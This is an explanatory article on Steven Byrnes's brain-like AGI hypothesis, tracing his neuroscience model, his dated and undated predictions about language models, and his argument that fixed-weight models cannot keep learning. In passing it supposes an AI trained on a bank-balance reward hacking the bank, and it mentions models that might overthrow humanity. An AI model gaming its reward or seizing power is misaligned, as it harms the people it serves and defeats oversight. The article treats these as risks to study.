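# How brain-like AGI proponents interpreted language-model progress, 2022–2025

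## What brain-like AGI means and who expects it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, most people who expect AGI soon have expected it to grow out of language models, which are neural networks that developers pretrain to predict text and then train further. A minority of AI safety researchers instead expects brain-like AGI, which would use a learning algorithm that works on the same principles as the human brain's, whether engineers copy it from neuroscience or reinvent it. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher who has blogged about AGI since 2019, has made the fullest case for expecting brain-like AGI.

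In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes places himself in a small minority, estimating that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He bets instead on a change of paradigm. He claims that language models will not become transformative AI, meaning AI that radically changes the world, and that a brain-like algorithm will. The first claim does not imply the second, since someone may doubt language models without expecting the brain's algorithm to replace them. Someone may also admire the brain's algorithm but think that language models already have most of it.

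### A learner with a built-in teacher

The hypothesis starts from the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes calls its learning algorithm the "secret sauce" of human intelligence. He thinks the algorithm is large, roughly uniform across regions, and more powerful than a language model. He says that nobody knows how it works today, but that someone will eventually reverse-engineer it or find something similar, and that AGI and then superintelligence will follow.

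In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes (2022) says that a brain region learns from scratch if its signals at first help the animal no more often than chance, and become useful only through learning within that animal's life. A new artificial neural network starts the same way, because its weights, the numbers that training changes, begin at random values and its first outputs are garbage. Genes still matter a great deal on this account, because they supply the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns, but they do not supply the content.

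Byrnes puts the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum (a deeper structure that helps evaluate actions) in this category. He calls them the Learning Subsystem and says they make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. He calls the rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem, which is largely hardwired and works from birth.

*Two subsystems* (2022), the next post in his series, uses the example of a mouse to explain why an animal would need both. An expanding dark blob overhead often means a swooping bird, and a mouse that had to learn this from experience might be killed first. So mice have a brainstem circuit that detects the blob and connects directly to a circuit for running away. The visual cortex could not do that job. It may come to represent expanding blobs, but which neurons do so depends on what the mouse has seen, so the genes cannot wire those neurons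 to anything in advance.

The Steering Subsystem also supplies rewards, and much of the theory depends on them. Humans and squirrels have vaguely similar learning algorithms in the cortex, yet people learn to seek status and squirrels learn to bury nuts. Byrnes attributes this difference to their brainstems, which reward different things, much as a single program can learn chess or Go depending on what its programmers reward.

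The evidence for this is suggestive and mostly indirect. The cortex has a broadly similar structure throughout, though different parts handle vision, speech and planning, which makes sense if one learning algorithm adapts to different inputs. The cerebellum has some 50 billion granule cells, and Byrnes finds it hard to imagine how a genome of under a gigabyte could specify the connections of each. If those connections are random at small scale, whatever receives the cells' signals has to learn to use them. Newborns should provide the best test, since even a three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds to learn from, but researchers still dispute whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue.

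Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from how well the assumption has helped him explain other facts about the mind. That is a good reason for him to keep using it, but a weaker reason for others to adopt it, since he also judges whether the explanations are satisfactory. He says evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker would strongly disagree with the assumption, because they think the cortex has innate modules.

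### From reward to action

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned reward. Model-based reinforcement learning adds a learned model of the world, which the system uses to predict an action's results before taking it. The distinction between model-based and model-free learning is standard in neuroscience. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2020) describes two decision systems in the brain, one automatic and one deliberative, that run qualitatively different calculations. A commuter who turns left at the lights because left has always worked is relying on model-free learning. If she remembers that the bridge is closed and works out another route, she is planning with a model.

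Byrnes's version works as a loop. The cortex produces a thought, such as going to the gym. Circuits in the striatum, which he calls Thought Assessors, predict what the thought will lead to in terms the Steering Subsystem can use, such as a sweet taste soon, goosebumps, or a good or bad result overall. The Steering Subsystem combines these predictions with its own information about hunger, pain and so on, and scores the thought. A thought that scores well persists and can move muscles. If the score is bad, the cortex drops the thought and produces another, perhaps going to the café. Over a lifetime, the cortex gets better at producing thoughts that score well, and the Thought Assessors get better at predicting the score.

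Engineers call this kind of arrangement actor-critic, because one part proposes and another evaluates. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be a type of actor-critic system that nobody has invented yet. For safety purposes, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) places brain-like AGI closer to MuZero than to any language model. MuZero is a DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a model it learned for itself.

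### How a language model comes to behave as it does

A language model also starts from random weights. During pretraining, developers feed the network an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people, and it predicts each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of these predictions, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. This is imitation learning, because the network has learned to output what the writer would have written next.

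Fine-tuning turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. More recently, laboratories have added reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as arithmetic or code that has to pass tests, and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct answers.

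After training, a language model's weights normally stay fixed. Whatever the model learns about a particular job has to fit in its context window, the text it can read at once, including its own notes. A brain has no cut-off between training and use, and Byrnes's theoretical argument about continual learning depends on this difference.

Byrnes also finds pretraining itself strange, because it turns observations directly into behaviour. When the next letter in the text is "a", the network becomes more likely to output "a". By contrast, a teenager who watches a skateboarder learns something about skateboarding but takes it up only if she wants to, which is more likely if she admires the skateboarder than if she despises him. Byrnes holds that such desires always trace back to reward. So when a language model does something skilful, he says, the explanation is 99% that people would write such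 a thing in similar circumstances. A brain-like AGI would do the same thing as part of a plan that appealed to it because of past and present rewards.

Byrnes explains the 99% figure with a partly made-up example in *Foom & Doom 2*. A network might produce a correct proof of some hard theorem with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RLHF and 30% after RLVR. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, pretraining contributes about 156 bits, RLHF about 3 and RLVR about 5, so pretraining accounts for some 95% of the total. This is a reasonable measure of how far each stage narrows down the possibilities, but a poor guide to usefulness. A system that proves the theorem 30% of the time is far more useful than one that proves it 0.1% of the time, and that whole improvement comes from RLHF and RLVR, which contribute only 5% of the bits.

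Byrnes allowed that his rule of thumb about where a model's abilities come from might stop holding if RLVR grew large enough. This concession does not narrow his bet, because by 2026 he regarded RLVR as part of what "LLM" means. His doubts therefore apply to language models trained with any amount of it.

### A danger to prepare for

None of this is a proposal to build brain-like AGI. Byrnes compares himself to someone working on earthquake safety, who expects earthquakes but would much rather they didn't happen. *Foom & Doom 1* expresses a desperate hope that researchers trying to work out the cortex's algorithm will keep failing, at least until there is a far better plan for safety.

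His worry stems from the source of a system's goals. A language model picks up human habits, including decent ones, from the text it imitates. A brain-like AGI would get its motives from a reward function that programmers write, and nobody knows how to write one that reliably produces kindness or obedience. *Two subsystems* gives the example of a reward for increasing a bank balance, which would work well until the system became capable enough to hack the bank. Human social instincts might be better to copy, but engineers could build AGI without finding out how the hypothalamus produces them.

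He also does not expect much warning. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that a single consumer gaming graphics card could train a human-level system, and that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. He does not defend the hardware figure there, and the research figure relies on his belief that intelligence has a fairly simple core.

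Jeff Hawkins, who founded a company to reverse-engineer the neocortex, holds a very similar two-part view of the brain but argues against catastrophic risk in his book *A Thousand Brains*. He does so partly on the ground that the neocortex learns a model of the world and has no goals of its own. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex by itself. He argues that a working AGI would need a part that supplies its rewards, and that its safety would depend on that part.

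### Who holds the view

Byrnes has by far the fullest public record on both claims in the bet. Researchers often mentioned with him agree with him less than one might expect.

Seth Herd, whom Byrnes names as a coworker, comes closest. Herd worked for a long time in a laboratory that built detailed models of the cortex, and in 2025 he agreed that language models by themselves were hitting a wall. But he thinks they can reach AGI once developers combine them with memory systems and clever prompting, and he expects this to happen before anyone builds something strictly brain-like.

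Adam Marblestone, who has worked on theories of how the brain trains itself since 2016, warmly endorses Byrnes's neuroscience in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. He cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if the species-specific detail lies there and the cortex is generic. But Marblestone thinks modern AI has "substantially mastered" architectures and learning rules, and that researchers have most left to learn from neuroscience about training signals, whereas Byrnes thinks the missing ingredient is the learning algorithm. Marblestone also leaves open that large enough language models might suffice, in which case, he says, we would not learn much about AI safety from Byrnes's model of the brain.

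The case for counting anyone else as a proponent is weak. Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist, has endorsed the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, and Dileep George, who builds brain-inspired AI, gives a similar account of two subsystems. Byrnes is only guessing that they would accept most of his hypothesis. A view about how the cortex learns also does not commit O'Reilly, George or Hawkins to a forecast about language models.

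### Has deep learning already found the trick?

Byrnes believes a better algorithm exists mainly because human brains already run one. The instructions for building a brain fit into a rather small genome, and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain design invented farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the six or so layers of the cortex do, but simulations built on those theories remain rudimentary. He infers that nobody has discovered the real algorithm yet. To the objection that somebody would have found something so valuable by now, he answers that simple ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, sometimes take a long time to appear.

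The human brain shows that some algorithm reaches human intelligence, but not that this algorithm is unlike deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that also produces language models. Neuroscientists may lack a theory of the cortex because its method is new to science, or because biological neurons carry out a familiar kind of learning in a form that is hard to recognise.

Beren Millidge leans towards the familiar kind of AGI. Asterisk lists him with Byrnes among the few who have tried to connect this picture of the brain with AI alignment. He has written that machine-learning models have basically revealed many of the cortex's secrets.

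Jacob Cannell started from premises that Byrnes would mostly accept. His post *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) describes the brain as a general-purpose learning system rather than a patchwork of genetically programmed modules. Cannell took the early successes of deep learning as proof that simple architectures with general learning were a path to AGI, perhaps the only viable one. He also noted that some networks had developed internal representations resembling those in the corresponding regions of cortex. This resemblance is real but limited evidence, since two different learning algorithms can arrive at similar representations of the same images. Cannell argued that deep learning shows how a simple learning rule can produce complicated, specialised circuits, but denied having said that it is how the brain works. *A Decade Later* (2025) treats the progress since 2015 as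 validation, though the piece comes from the company that Cannell runs.

Cannell granted that language models were weak in planning and creativity and lacked components that intelligent brains use for search. He attributed this mostly to the limits of current hardware and algorithms and expected a solution soon. One can also accept all of Byrnes's account of brain anatomy but reject his forecast. If the cortex mainly builds a predictive model of the world, a pretrained language model may already do roughly the cortex's job but lack counterparts to the striatum, hypothalamus and brainstem. AGI would then look like a language model with those parts added.

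Byrnes rejects this because he thinks the difference lies in how the cortex learns, and that more data, more RLVR or better surrounding software won't make up for it. As of June 2026 he had not published a full case for that belief and did not plan to. His reasons are scattered across posts and comments.

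## What they predicted about language models

Byrnes's predictions about language models are easier to find than his reasons for them. Most come from an introductory series in 2022, a post on the plateau claim in April 2023, and *Foom & Doom 1* in June 2025. Over those three years, his claim about what language models could not do became broader and more confident. Although the predictions are bluntly worded, few include a date or a number, which makes them harder to score.

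### The 2022 series

The series opened on 26 January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, with *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* In it, Byrnes divided possible AGI into brain-like AGI, "prosaic" AGI (which would resemble the most impressive deep neural networks of the time), and anything else. He wrote that engineers would "probably not" get AGI if they just kept making one of the most popular models bigger, without significant new insights or changes of architecture.

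This was a modest claim, since someone could expect AGI from neural networks and still think it would take a few new ideas. Byrnes allowed for this. If deep networks lacked something important for intelligence, he wrote, somebody would probably add a component that supplied it, and people could then have a "pointless semantic debate" about whether the result was still prosaic. The answer may not matter for safety research, but anyone scoring the forecast has to decide whether such a system counts. Byrnes compared the situation to guessing in 1870 what flying machines would look like. "Like birds", "like airships" and "neither" would all have been partly right, because the Wright brothers studied soaring birds, left out the flapping and used propellers, which airships also had.

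Byrnes was more definite about the positive half of his bet, putting the probability of AGI brain-like enough to make his series "very relevant" at much more than 50%. He also described an ability that he judged mostly or totally absent from the most popular machine-learning algorithms, though he did not say it would stay absent. A person who thinks "I'm going to the store" combines an immediate action, predictions about the next minute and the next hour, and a plan that she can rearrange on the way, all within a model of the world that lets her reason about causes and about what might have been.

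Some people in machine learning thought that prosaic AGI would arrive too soon for any other research programme to matter. Byrnes said he would be "awfully surprised" if that happened. He conceded that if prosaic AGI was, say, five years away, there was almost certainly no need to think about brain-like AGI, but he thought that was a very big "if". This is about as close as the series comes to a deadline for language models, and the date is uncertain. Five years from the original post is January 2027, but the passage now refers to something Byrnes wrote in 2023, so he must have added part of it later. He revised the post in July 2024, and his changelog lists new examples and links but no change to the estimates.

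He finished the series in May 2022 and summed it up in *Intro to brain like AGI safety series just finished*, where he described building brain-like AGI as an ongoing project that might well be completed "within the next decade or two", or by 2032 or 2042.

### The plateau claim

On 27 April 2023, six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Byrnes (2023) called himself an "LLM plateau-ist", meaning someone who thinks that language models will plateau in capabilities before they reach the level of transformative AI. He wrote the post, *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, to stop people from inferring that AI would be safe if language models fell short, and did not argue in it that they would.

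The definition refers to six categories of future AI, lettered A to F and ordered roughly from most to least like language models. A and B are language models, and A is the closest to simply making them bigger. *Summaries of top forum posts 24th 30th April 2023* (2023), a digest written that week, paraphrased the range as a language model, something similar to or involving one, or a quite different algorithm. C, which is much broader than A and B, fits the middle description, and D to F are the quite different algorithms. D and E appear to differ in whether the system is a deep neural network, since Byrnes explained his preference for E by saying that the brain's networks are not "deep" and differ from artificial ones in other ways.

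A plateau-ist, by this definition, rules out A and B and usually C. In a footnote, Byrnes put "pretty low weight" on A and B, and also on C, though he said he was nervous about dismissing C because it included many possibilities that had never occurred to him. He gave F negligible weight. He thought E was the most likely, and believed he might be the only full-time researcher on catastrophic AI risk who thought so.

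These categories do not cleanly separate the two halves of the bet. Byrnes said that AGI based on model-based reinforcement learning, the kind he studies, could exist in C, D or E. A planner that learns from reward and uses a large language model as its model of the world would probably belong in C. Byrnes could reasonably cite the planner as support for his view, and critics could reasonably cite the language model against it.

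Byrnes described two ways to reach the plateau claim. One is to argue from theory that language models are not built to do what transformative AI must do. The other is to look at current models, find them unimpressive, and calculate that the world will run out of data or computing power before they get good enough. A strong new model weakens the empirical argument, but it weakens the theoretical one only if it does something the theory rules out. Byrnes said his own doubts were mainly theoretical.

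He gave dates only for the near term. He said plateau-ists could "feel pretty good" that transformative AI would not come in 2023, and that it would probably not come in 2024 either. Beyond that, he thought everyone should be increasingly uncertain, because 10 or 20 years was more than enough time to invent, develop and scale up new techniques. Both near-term predictions came true, but he deserves little credit for them, because even someone who believed that language models would reach AGI by 2030 could have expected nothing transformative within twenty months.

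A reader asked in the comments of *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* how well Byrnes's view had predicted GPT-4. Byrnes replied that he would never try to persuade anyone with his forecasting record, which was "basically nonexistent". He had not got much useful work out of GPT-4 and was using it only for copy-editing, though he said he might be bad at prompting it. He was influenced less by the model than by friends who had used language models far more than he had and who thought GPT was rapidly approaching the singularity. He also said that, until the month before, he had not considered that language models might be powerful enough to overthrow humanity even if they were not the most powerful kind of AI. He still thought this would not happen, but not confidently enough to argue against preparing for it.

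In the same comments, Byrnes predicted more specifically that AI could not reach dangerous levels of capability unless reinforcement learning played a central part, a view he had formed while studying the brain. He did not count RLHF, because it was a fine-tuning step at the end. He thought language models had succeeded largely because researchers gave up on reinforcement learning, which they could not get to work well, although it works very well in people.

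Laboratories have since trained language models with far more reinforcement learning, through RLVR. This supports Byrnes's view that reinforcement learning was worth having, but it also makes his prediction less useful for deciding between paradigms, since a language model trained heavily by RLVR might meet the requirement without resembling a brain.

### Reasons he kept to himself

Byrnes wrote in April 2023 that he had "various idiosyncratic grand ideas" about what powerful AI requires and what language models lack. He did not publish most of them because correct ideas might help someone build transformative AI slightly sooner, which he thought would be bad, and nobody would lose anything by not hearing wrong ones. He acknowledged that sharing them would also do some good, but thought the harm would mostly outweigh it.

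One commenter agreed with him that language models would never become AGI and said that AGI would require something not too different from systems already in use, but preferred not to say much more. Another expected networks not much different from those of 2015 to reach AGI, given enough computing power. This commenter thought GPT-4 fell short mainly because its hardware and design speed up learning from past data much more than the generation of new experience, and added that further details were probably best not discussed in public.

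The policy is consistent with Byrnes's fears, but it makes his view hard for outsiders to evaluate. They can only take his secret arguments on trust, and by his own account he had no record of successful forecasts to justify that trust. It is also hard for them to know which results should count against him. If one of his unpublished reasons implied that language models could never learn a certain skill, and a model learned it in 2025, only Byrnes would know that his case had weakened. If he later dropped that reason and relied on others, outsiders would see no change in his position.

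He would also find it hard to get full credit for being right. If language models do stop short of transformative AI, the cause might be the one he had in mind or something different, such as a shortage of electricity. He could have avoided much of this problem, at little risk, by leaving a sealed, dated copy of his reasons with a trusted colleague.

Byrnes kept only part of his case private. He had already written publicly about planning, reinforcement learning and the brain's ability to keep learning, and he later published his argument about imitation. Outsiders can assess those parts. But in 2023 he called the need for reinforcement learning "just one of many things", so refuting a published argument might not change his view much.

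### "Not soon, not ever"

In *Foom & Doom 1*, published on 23 June 2025, Byrnes said that language models would not scale to superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", even if developers added images and sound, RLVR, scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its work) or anything else. He no longer qualified the prediction with "probably". He again declined to argue for it, but said that he could be wrong and did not want to discourage other people from planning for that possibility.

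Byrnes's claim was now broader and stated more firmly. In 2022 he had doubted that existing models would become AGI through size alone. In 2025 he used "LLM" for a large class of systems, including models trained on several kinds of data, trained further after pretraining, and equipped with tools. Anyone who is sure that all of these will fail to become AGI must be at least as sure that size alone will not be enough. So either Byrnes had become much more confident about his original question, or "probably not" had understated his view in 2022. He does not say which in *Foom & Doom 1*, and the reasons he kept to himself might explain the difference.

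He did offer a concrete test, which was whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and increase its revenue to $1 billion a year without any human intervention. As of 2025, he wrote, no AI came close, and he expected that language models would never manage projects of that kind. Existing AI could do parts of the work, but people had to keep stepping in to assign tasks and hold the larger project together. He asked readers to imagine humans with the same limitation, who could run a company only if angels repeatedly told them what to do next.

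The test, a billion dollars of revenue, is easy to verify and covers many abilities at once. To pass it, an AI would have to notice its mistakes, learn an unfamiliar market and keep working toward its goal for years. If a language model did this, Byrnes's claim would be wrong.

We would learn much less if no model does it. Companies take years to grow, so a capable system might not pass until long after it had the necessary skills. Banks, courts and customers may insist on dealing with a person, and an AI that needed one human signature would fail a test of zero intervention for reasons unrelated to its intelligence. Byrnes also did not say whether an unaided language model earning $1 million a year should make him less confident, or what he would expect to see first if he were wrong.

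He also didn't say when the test should end. He wrote in 2023 that we would find out "soon enough" whether the plateau claim was right, and in 2025 that we would find out "quite soon". But because he predicted "never", a single success would refute the prediction at any time, while each year without one confirms it only a little.

He made a related prediction about the economy, that superintelligence would appear in a world not wildly different from that of 2025. Language models would be "better, cheaper, and far more widespread" by then, but people would take them for granted and complain about them, as they do with mobile phones. He quoted a forecast of the kind of growth he did not expect, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. If language models caused growth on that scale, he would be wrong whether or not one of them had founded a company. He also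 predicted that language models would remain research tools and not become autonomous researchers.

### What would come instead

The forecasts about brain-like AGI itself are more numerical but harder to check. Byrnes estimated that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system. This estimate developed from his 2023 claim that the computing power behind GPT-4, or even much less, would be plenty for transformative AI, given better algorithms. He argued then that a human brain performs fewer calculations per second than one good graphics processor and almost certainly has less memory than a thousand of them.

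*Foom & Doom 1* puts the saving in training compute at a factor of 1,000 compared with the language models that companies were training in 2022. Byrnes cites an estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, so his figure implies about 2 × 10²². He expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that can each perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. At full speed, ten of them would finish in about 23 days, which is near his guess of "a couple weeks". A gaming card is several times slower than one H100 and would need a few years, whereas he guesses many months. This mismatch is small compared with a thousandfold saving, but it shows that the numbers are rough.

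He estimated that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He contrasted this with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence and, by his account, the same step takes millions of person-years. He expected the step to take zero to two calendar years. At the low end, he thought a single training run might go from looking irrelevant to being superintelligent in the same week.

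This follows from his view of imitation. A language model becomes useful early because it gets much of its competence from people who have already worked things out. Byrnes thinks that existing human knowledge then limits how capable it can become. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. It would look unimpressive for most of its training. By the time it could use language and do intellectual work that language models could not, it would already have overcome every obstacle that Byrnes can think of, and more training would take it past human level. To support the comparison, he cites Nicaraguan Sign Language. Children created it without a grammatical language to copy, which a language model trained on no grammatical text would not do.

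In a long reply, one commenter disputes nearly every step. The commenter expects weak versions of any new method to appear first, running inefficiently on very large clusters. Engineers could combine them with language models, or train them on human text even though brains do not learn that way, to make them useful sooner. The new method would then improve in public over years. The commenter doubts even the AlphaZero precedent, estimating that such a system needs 30 to 300 times more computing power to get from skilled human to strongly superhuman play, and pointing out that computer programs took many years to pass through the human range at chess and Go.

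The commenter also denies that a simple core means quick development. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but researchers still needed years to get from that core to current systems. Byrnes's best answer is that progress would be slow only if some bottleneck took a long time to remove, and he cannot think of one. He adds that once people understood the brain's method in outline, some 100,000 neuroscience papers would help them fill in the details. But that he cannot think of a bottleneck is weak evidence that there isn't one, especially when nobody knows how the algorithm works. The commenter's objection about mixing methods seems particularly hard to answer, because companies that already own huge clusters and collections of text would have every reason to use both.

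Byrnes expected all this to happen in "probably 5 to 25 years", or between 2030 and 2050. He would not rule out the early date, because language models had gone from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. But from what he saw of the research, he doubted that anyone would get there in under five years. His wording in 2022 had implied 2032 or 2042, so three years of progress in language models had not brought his expected date much closer. This makes sense if he thought that progress was not leading toward AGI. He also said that nobody knows when the new paradigm will come, and that he spends little time on the question because people should prepare for both dates.

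### Did he forecast a stall?

Byrnes defined the plateau only in relation to transformative AI, so a language model could pass every examination and still fall below his ceiling if it could not run a large project alone. He never forecast a score on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, and in *Foom & Doom 1* he said outright that he expected better models. The rising scores of 2024 and 2025 therefore do not refute his claim, though readers often take it to mean that language models would soon stop improving on benchmarks.

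Byrnes is partly to blame for the misreading. "Plateau" normally describes a curve that has gone flat, and a footnote to his 2023 post makes the misreading more likely. In it, he assumed that language models were so far ahead of other approaches that they would either "plateau soon" or reach transformative AI first. He also offered a weaker version, in which language models might instead fall back to a "much much slower rate of improvement" that let another approach overtake them. With those phrases he did predict some kind of slowdown, and fast progress since then is evidence against that prediction. Byrnes withdrew the word "plateau" in 2026.

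Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, made the broader claim much more directly. According to *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall*, he coined the phrase "deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022 and argued in April 2024 that language models had reached diminishing returns. In his 2022 series, Byrnes names Marcus and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell as prominent advocates of the view that brain-like AGI is possible but prosaic AGI is not. So people who agreed about where AGI would come from could still make different forecasts about language models. A strong new model counts more against a prediction of diminishing returns than against a prediction that one important ability would always be missing.

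There are few dated predictions from others with views close to Byrnes's. One commenter with a fairly similar view said in April 2023 that GPT-4 had not surprised them, but it is easy to feel unsurprised in hindsight. Another expected language models to plateau, but only after they were good enough to help people build better successors, which would help build better ones still. An automated process could then try millions of ideas and stumble on the missing algorithm. In that case, Byrnes would be right that an algorithm was missing but wrong about how important language models were in finding it.

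*A Bear Case*, a set of sceptical predictions from outside the brain-like-AGI camp, gives more detail about where language models should succeed. It lists problems that resemble their training data, and tasks such as brainstorming, in which the user unwittingly does the hard part by picking out the good ideas. Critics can therefore test the forecast well before AGI exists. A model that solved an unfamiliar problem with an objectively right answer, without guidance, would count against it.

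### The predictions sorted

All the predictions below are Byrnes's. "Testable but undated" means that events could prove a prediction wrong before brain-like AGI exists, but he set no date for judging it right. The arrival estimates don't fit the last category perfectly, since they would also be wrong if their dates passed without brain-like AGI.

| Date | Prediction | Stated confidence | Status |
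|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Making existing models bigger, with no significant new ideas, will not produce AGI | "Probably not" | Testable but undated |
| January 2022, revised July 2024 | Prosaic AGI will not come so soon that other research has no chance | Would be "awfully surprised" | Testable but undated |
| January 2022 | AGI will be brain-like enough to make his series very relevant | Much more than 50% | Untestable until AGI exists |
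| May 2022 | Brain-like AGI will be finished within a decade or two | "May well" | Untestable until AGI exists |
| April 2023 | No transformative AI in 2023 | "Pretty good" | Tested: correct |
| April 2023 | No transformative AI in 2024 | "Probably" | Tested: correct |
| April 2023 | Language models will stop short of transformative AI | "Pretty low weight" on A, B and C | Testable but undated |
| April 2023 | Dangerous AI will need reinforcement learning in a central role | Believed it, but "the jury's out" | Testable but undated |
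| June 2025 | Language models will never reach superintelligence, even with RLVR and scaffolding | "Not ever", but "I could be wrong" | Testable but undated |
| June 2025 | Language models will never found a company and take it to $1 billion a year unaided | "Never" | Testable but undated |
| June 2025 | Language models will remain research tools | Expected, with no figure | Testable but undated |
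| June 2025 | The world will not be wildly different when superintelligence arrives | "Probably" | Testable but undated |
| June 2025 | About one gaming graphics card will be enough to train human-level AI | A guess | Untestable until AGI exists |
| June 2025 | The step from first impressive result to superintelligence will take 0–30 person-years | "Maybe" | Untestable until AGI exists |
| June 2025 | The new paradigm will arrive in 5–25 years | "Probably" | Untestable until AGI exists |

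## The theoretical argument that language models cannot keep learning

In March 2026, Byrnes published his fullest argument that a language model with fixed weights cannot keep learning as a person does. This belief, which he had held for years, was one of those behind the plateau claim. He wrote out the argument only after making his predictions, so it helps explain them but is not a further forecast.

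The argument depends largely on what counts as learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Byrnes uses a stricter definition, which requires a learner to change its weights permanently. His standard examples are AlphaZero, the human brain and the deep Q-network, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games. Each can start from random weights and reach expert level, build new learning on old, and discover things that nobody has shown it. An assistant that saves a user's favourite colour in a database does none of this. Byrnes says that no set of notes could replace the 20 years in which a 15-year-old becomes a world expert, and that no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

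A model might gain the same abilities without changing its weights, so Byrnes needs an argument beyond the definition to show that it can't.

### Copying a learner

Suppose a deep Q-network starts playing the Atari game Breakout with random weights. It estimates how much reward each move will lead to, then adjusts its weights to bring the estimates closer to what happens next. After a million of these steps, it plays well. Engineers then train a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, to predict each move in the record of that run, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. Finally, they freeze its weights and let it play.

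The deep Q-network could keep improving for another ten million moves, and might find strategies that appear nowhere in the record. Byrnes says the transformer would not, even if its context window held all ten million moves. To match the deep Q-network, the transformer would have to work out what the deep Q-network's weights would be after millions more adjustments, using only its own activations, the temporary values it calculates as it reads. He thinks the only practical way to find out is to make the adjustments. A programmer can write code that does this, but the resulting system would be an actual deep Q-network.

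Byrnes accepts that imitation could succeed in principle. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program, including the one that trains a deep Q-network, and would eventually settle on it. Real systems can't search so widely. He notes that even fairly ambitious searches for new learning algorithms choose among options that take about 100 bits to specify, far less information than a learning algorithm's source code contains.

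He also accepts that a language model with fixed weights can learn a little. He says it can imitate a person, Joe, as he is today, and Joe after a month of studying introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics that its training data already covers. But he says it can't imitate how Joe changes during the month, or at least not in a way that would carry over to someone who spends years building a field that the data does not cover.

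The argument is strongest as a claim about exact copying. Some learning processes have shortcuts. For example, a program that fits a straight line to data through a million small adjustments ends up with the same line that a short formula gives. Nobody knows a formula like this for deep networks, so Byrnes is probably right that predicting the state of a network after millions of updates takes about as much work as running the updates. But as one commenter pointed out, a model could get good at Breakout without matching the deep Q-network move for move. Byrnes answered a similar question by saying that an awful lot can happen in millions of steps that build on one another. This answer supports his argument only if every other way of getting good also needs a very long chain of steps.

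### Five separate claims

Some readers thought the post was about pretraining alone, and others thought it was about every language model. Byrnes admitted that he had been "a bit sloppy" and separated his beliefs in the comments:

- Language models get their abilities mainly from imitation.
- Imitation learning cannot teach a model to keep learning.
- No other kind of meta-learning (training a model to be a learner) can do it either, including RLVR.
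- A context window cannot replace weights when it contains many new concepts that depend on one another.
- A closed system of language models cannot invent useful new concepts and train them into its own weights.

The claim about meta-learning matters more than the narrower one about imitation, because developers now train language models heavily with RLVR rather than by imitation alone. It also follows more naturally from the argument. If a fixed network cannot reproduce millions of updates, it makes no difference how its weights were chosen. One commenter said the argument would hold even if God had set the weights, and concluded that Byrnes was really objecting to the transformer.

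The claim about closed systems needs separate support, because a system that retrains itself does change its weights. Byrnes agrees that such a system would meet his definition of continual learning. He still thinks it would fail, but when a commenter asked why, he declined to continue the discussion and said that time would tell.

Byrnes's claim about imitation also has an exception. Another researcher, who had long shared his doubts about in-context learning, suggested using imitation to tune a system whose weights change as it runs. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle if programmers had already written a family of learning algorithms that included the right one. The researcher added that taking those doubts at face value had made their own predictions worse, and now leaned towards thinking that occasional fine-tuning would be enough.

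Byrnes also warned readers not to infer from the post that language models could never reach superintelligence. He believes they won't, but that conclusion depends on further premises, chiefly that superintelligence requires this kind of learning and that developers cannot add it to a language model.

### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes often illustrates the claim about context with a thought experiment. Developers remove linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, and everything that depends on it from a language model's training data, then train the model from scratch. They put linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask it tricky questions that the books do not answer directly, or ask it to develop the subject further. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail, and he thinks it would fail just as badly with the notes that Arthur Cayley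 made while inventing the matrix.

His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. A typical sentence in such a textbook relates row operations to elementary matrices, and means nothing to someone who knows neither. The model has only one forward pass (a single run through its layers) to understand enough of the textbook to write a useful first token. Its weights are the same when it starts on the second token, so the textbook and anything the model has written are as unintelligible to it as before. A human student's brain changes as she reads. If she could send her finished notes back to herself before the course began, she would still need weeks of study to understand them.

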